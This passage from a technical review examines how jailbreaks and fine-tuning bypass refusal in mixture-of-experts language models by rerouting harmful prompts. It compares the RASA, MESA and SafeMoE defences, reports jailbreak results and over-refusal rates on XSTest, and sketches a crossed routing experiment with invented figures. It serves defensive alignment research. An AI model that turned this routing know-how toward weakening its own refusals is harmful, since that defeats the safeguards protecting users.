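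The abstract of *SEAL* also reports a compliance rate of 4.8 per cent when the method is combined with a router-level defence. But the results section gives that figure for training three routed experts together with the shared ones, and the discussion leaves combinations with router-level defences to future work.

### Repairing the experts

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, study safety training itself, not how fine-tuning later weakens it. They suspect that training a whole model to refuse can lower the training error by changing the router to send harmful prompts to experts that already refuse. The experts that produced the unsafe answers then stay unchanged, and a reworded request may reach them again. Liang and colleagues call this an alignment shortcut.

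Their method, RASA, uses pairs of prompts with the same harmful intent, a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. Each expert gets the score

$$\Delta_{l,e}=P(\text{active}\mid\text{jailbreak})-P(\text{active}\mid\text{plain request})$$

where $P$ is how often the router selects expert $e$ in layer $l$. RASA freezes the router and trains the highest-scoring experts to refuse the jailbreaks. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to treat each jailbreak more like its plain version. Three rounds of this were enough.

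RASA raised OLMoE's rate of harmless answers on three families of jailbreak prompts from 47, 10 and 24 per cent to 100, 100 and 98 per cent. Qwen3-30B-A3B went from 4, 4 and 9 per cent to 100 per cent on all three. On requests from a collection that training had not used, OLMoE reached 99, 97 and 87 per cent. Both models also refused more harmless questions on XSTest, with refusals rising from 17 to 24 per cent in OLMoE and from 5 to 24 per cent in Qwen3. Even after Liang and colleagues extended the method to conversations, only about half of the attacks that adapted over a long conversation got harmless answers.

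They also tried SafeMoE, which reached only 53, 18 and 30 per cent in OLMoE and 12, 8 and 13 per cent in Qwen3. This task differs from the one Kim and colleagues set. SafeMoE keeps routing close to the original model's, and these original models already answered most of the jailbreaks, so it had few refusals to preserve.

RASA is meant to find particular experts, but in OLMoE it selected most of the experts in the first four layers. Over all training batches it selected between 234 and 265 experts for each jailbreak family, and 86 to 96 per cent of them were in those layers, which means at least 200 of the 256 experts there. When Liang and colleagues instead ranked experts by their average score over all the batches, the top 128 were spread almost evenly over the 16 layers. They attribute the difference to early-layer scores that vary widely between batches. A heatmap of these scores would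 therefore show a dark band at the bottom if it used batch maxima, and no band if it used averages. Neither pattern matches the drift that Kim and colleagues found in the upper layers, but they compared two versions of a model, whereas RASA's score compares two wordings of a prompt.

### Forcing the old routing on a retrained model

To test for the shortcut, Liang and colleagues recorded which experts the original OLMoE selected as it read each jailbreak. They then forced those selections on the retrained models while the models read the same prompt, and let them choose experts freely once they began to answer. The table gives the percentage of harmless answers:

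| Jailbreak family | Original model | Fully retrained, own routing | Fully retrained, original routing | RASA, own routing | RASA, original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| 3 | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

Under the original routing, full retraining kept 27, 49 and 41 per cent of its gain over the original model, so between half and three quarters of the improvement depended on the new routing. The rest must have come from changed weights, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that full retraining repaired some experts.

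The comparison with RASA is imperfect because RASA's routing was already five to nine times closer to the original by Kullback–Leibler divergence, so forcing the original selections on it changed much less. Forcing unfamiliar selections can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to refusal. A control that forced an equally large but irrelevant change in routing would show how much of the drop came from this disruption.

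### Sharing refusal among more experts

Sun and colleagues designed MESA to make refusal depend less on the router selecting a few critical experts, such as those *SAFEX* identified. It trains additional experts to refuse and the router to use them.

MESA ranks experts by how often the router selects them on a mixture of safety and general prompts, and gives each a cost

$$C(f)=\frac{1}{(f+\alpha)(100-f)^2}$$

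where $f$ is the expert's percentile rank (0 for the busiest) and $\alpha$ is a constant. With $\alpha=20$, the setting for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the cheapest expert is at the 20th percentile. The busiest costs 1.3 times as much and one at the 90th percentile 23 times as much. In Sun and colleagues' tests, training the busiest safety experts brought limited gains, while training rarely used experts damaged general ability. The final selection balances this cost against how often the original model used each expert.

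During training, one penalty moves harmful prompts towards the selected experts and another keeps general prompts on their original routes. Sun and colleagues also trained the parts separately. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, and of correct answers on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems:

| What they trained | DeepSeek: safe | DeepSeek: maths | Qwen3: safe | Qwen3: maths |
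|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.4 | 56.0 | 75.3 | 96.7 |
| Router only | 60.2 | 52.9 | 84.4 | 82.0 |
| All experts | 83.0 | 8.3 | 88.5 | 31.2 |
| Selected experts | 76.2 | 51.5 | 92.1 | 36.7 |
| Selected experts and router | 83.1 | 61.0 | 92.4 | 49.2 |
| The same, with MESA's routing penalties | 90.9 | 66.1 | 97.7 | 96.4 |

Training the router alone improved safety the least in both models, and on a second set of jailbreaks it lowered Qwen3's share of safe answers from 88 to 78 per cent. The experts evidently had to learn something too. Controlling the routing mattered most for preserving other abilities, since the penalties brought Qwen3's mathematics score back from 49 to 96 per cent. MESA still weakened some of Qwen3's other skills, lowering its score on a programming test from 75.6 to 69.4 per cent.

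This is evidence about how to add refusal, and a fine-tune might remove it in a different way. Sun and colleagues tested robustness by disabling experts or interfering with the router, without changing the weights. Their results show that refusal can withstand rerouting, but a fine-tune may also change the experts' weights.

### Crossing the experts with the routing

An experiment that separates the explanations runs all four combinations of experts and routing on the same harmful prompts. The numbers below are invented. They give refusals out of 100 requests, for an original model that refuses 90 and a fine-tuned version that refuses 30:

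| Invented example | Original routing | New routing |
|---|---|---|
| Original experts | 90 | 80 |
| Fine-tuned experts | 50 | 30 |

Combining the fine-tuned experts with the original routing loses 40 refusals, and combining the original experts with the new routing loses 10. Making both changes loses 60, 10 more than the sum, so each change removes more refusals when combined with the other. Averaging over the two possible orders of making the changes assigns 45 of the lost refusals to the experts and 15 to the routing.

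If the bottom-left cell were instead 88 and the top-right 35, nearly all the loss would come from routing. If both were close to 90, neither change alone would weaken refusal much. That could happen if the fine-tune altered experts that the original router rarely selects for harmful prompts and also made the router select them. Restoring either the experts or the routing would then bring back refusal, so it would make little sense to attribute the loss to only one of them.

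With 100 prompts per cell, the standard error of the 10-refusal interaction is about 8 refusals if the four results vary independently, so the test needs many more prompts. Replaying a model's own recorded routing should change nothing, so doing this is a useful check on the software. Forcing routing is simple for the prompt because both versions process the same tokens. For the answer, the analyst can run the other version on the same text as it is generated and copy its expert selections at each token.

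*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) uses a similar intervention for the routing half of such a test. It forces tokens onto chosen experts without changing the input each expert receives, and uses random or matched experts as controls. Forcing the experts associated with a text format changed what the model wrote, while forcing those associated with a concept made related words more probable but left the text largely unchanged. An analyst should therefore count refusals in full answers, because a shift in next-word probability may not change the reply.

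Liang and colleagues' transplants on OLMoE come close to a full two-by-two table of original and repaired experts and routers. Putting RASA's repaired experts into the original model raised harmless answers from 10 to 74 per cent. Putting the original versions of those experts back into the repaired model, which kept its new router, lowered them from 100 to 31 per cent. Read as such a table, about 67 points of the 90-point gain come from the experts and 23 from the router. Restoring the same number of random experts lowered the score only to 92 per cent, but this is a weak control because training had left most experts unchanged, and restoring those has no effect.

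The transplants are an imperfect fit because they exchange router weights instead of forcing particular selections, and the restored set may not include every expert that RASA changed at some point in training. RASA also strengthened refusal instead of weakening it, and it is designed to concentrate learning in selected experts, so the experts were likely from the start to account for a large share of the change. For the fully retrained model, the routing test covers three of the four combinations of experts and routing, omitting the original experts under the new routing.

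If a fine-tune changes attention, the hidden states also differ between the versions, so they need a further comparison. Crossing experts, routing and hidden states takes eight runs. A simpler test is enough for Kim and colleagues' main models, because the experts are identical in both versions and the two rows of the grid are therefore the same. The test would force the original expert selections on the fine-tuned OLMoE and count its unsafe answers again. If the figure fell from 62 per cent to near zero, the choice of experts would be responsible. If it barely moved, the cause would be the altered hidden states, acting through the same experts or bypassing them.
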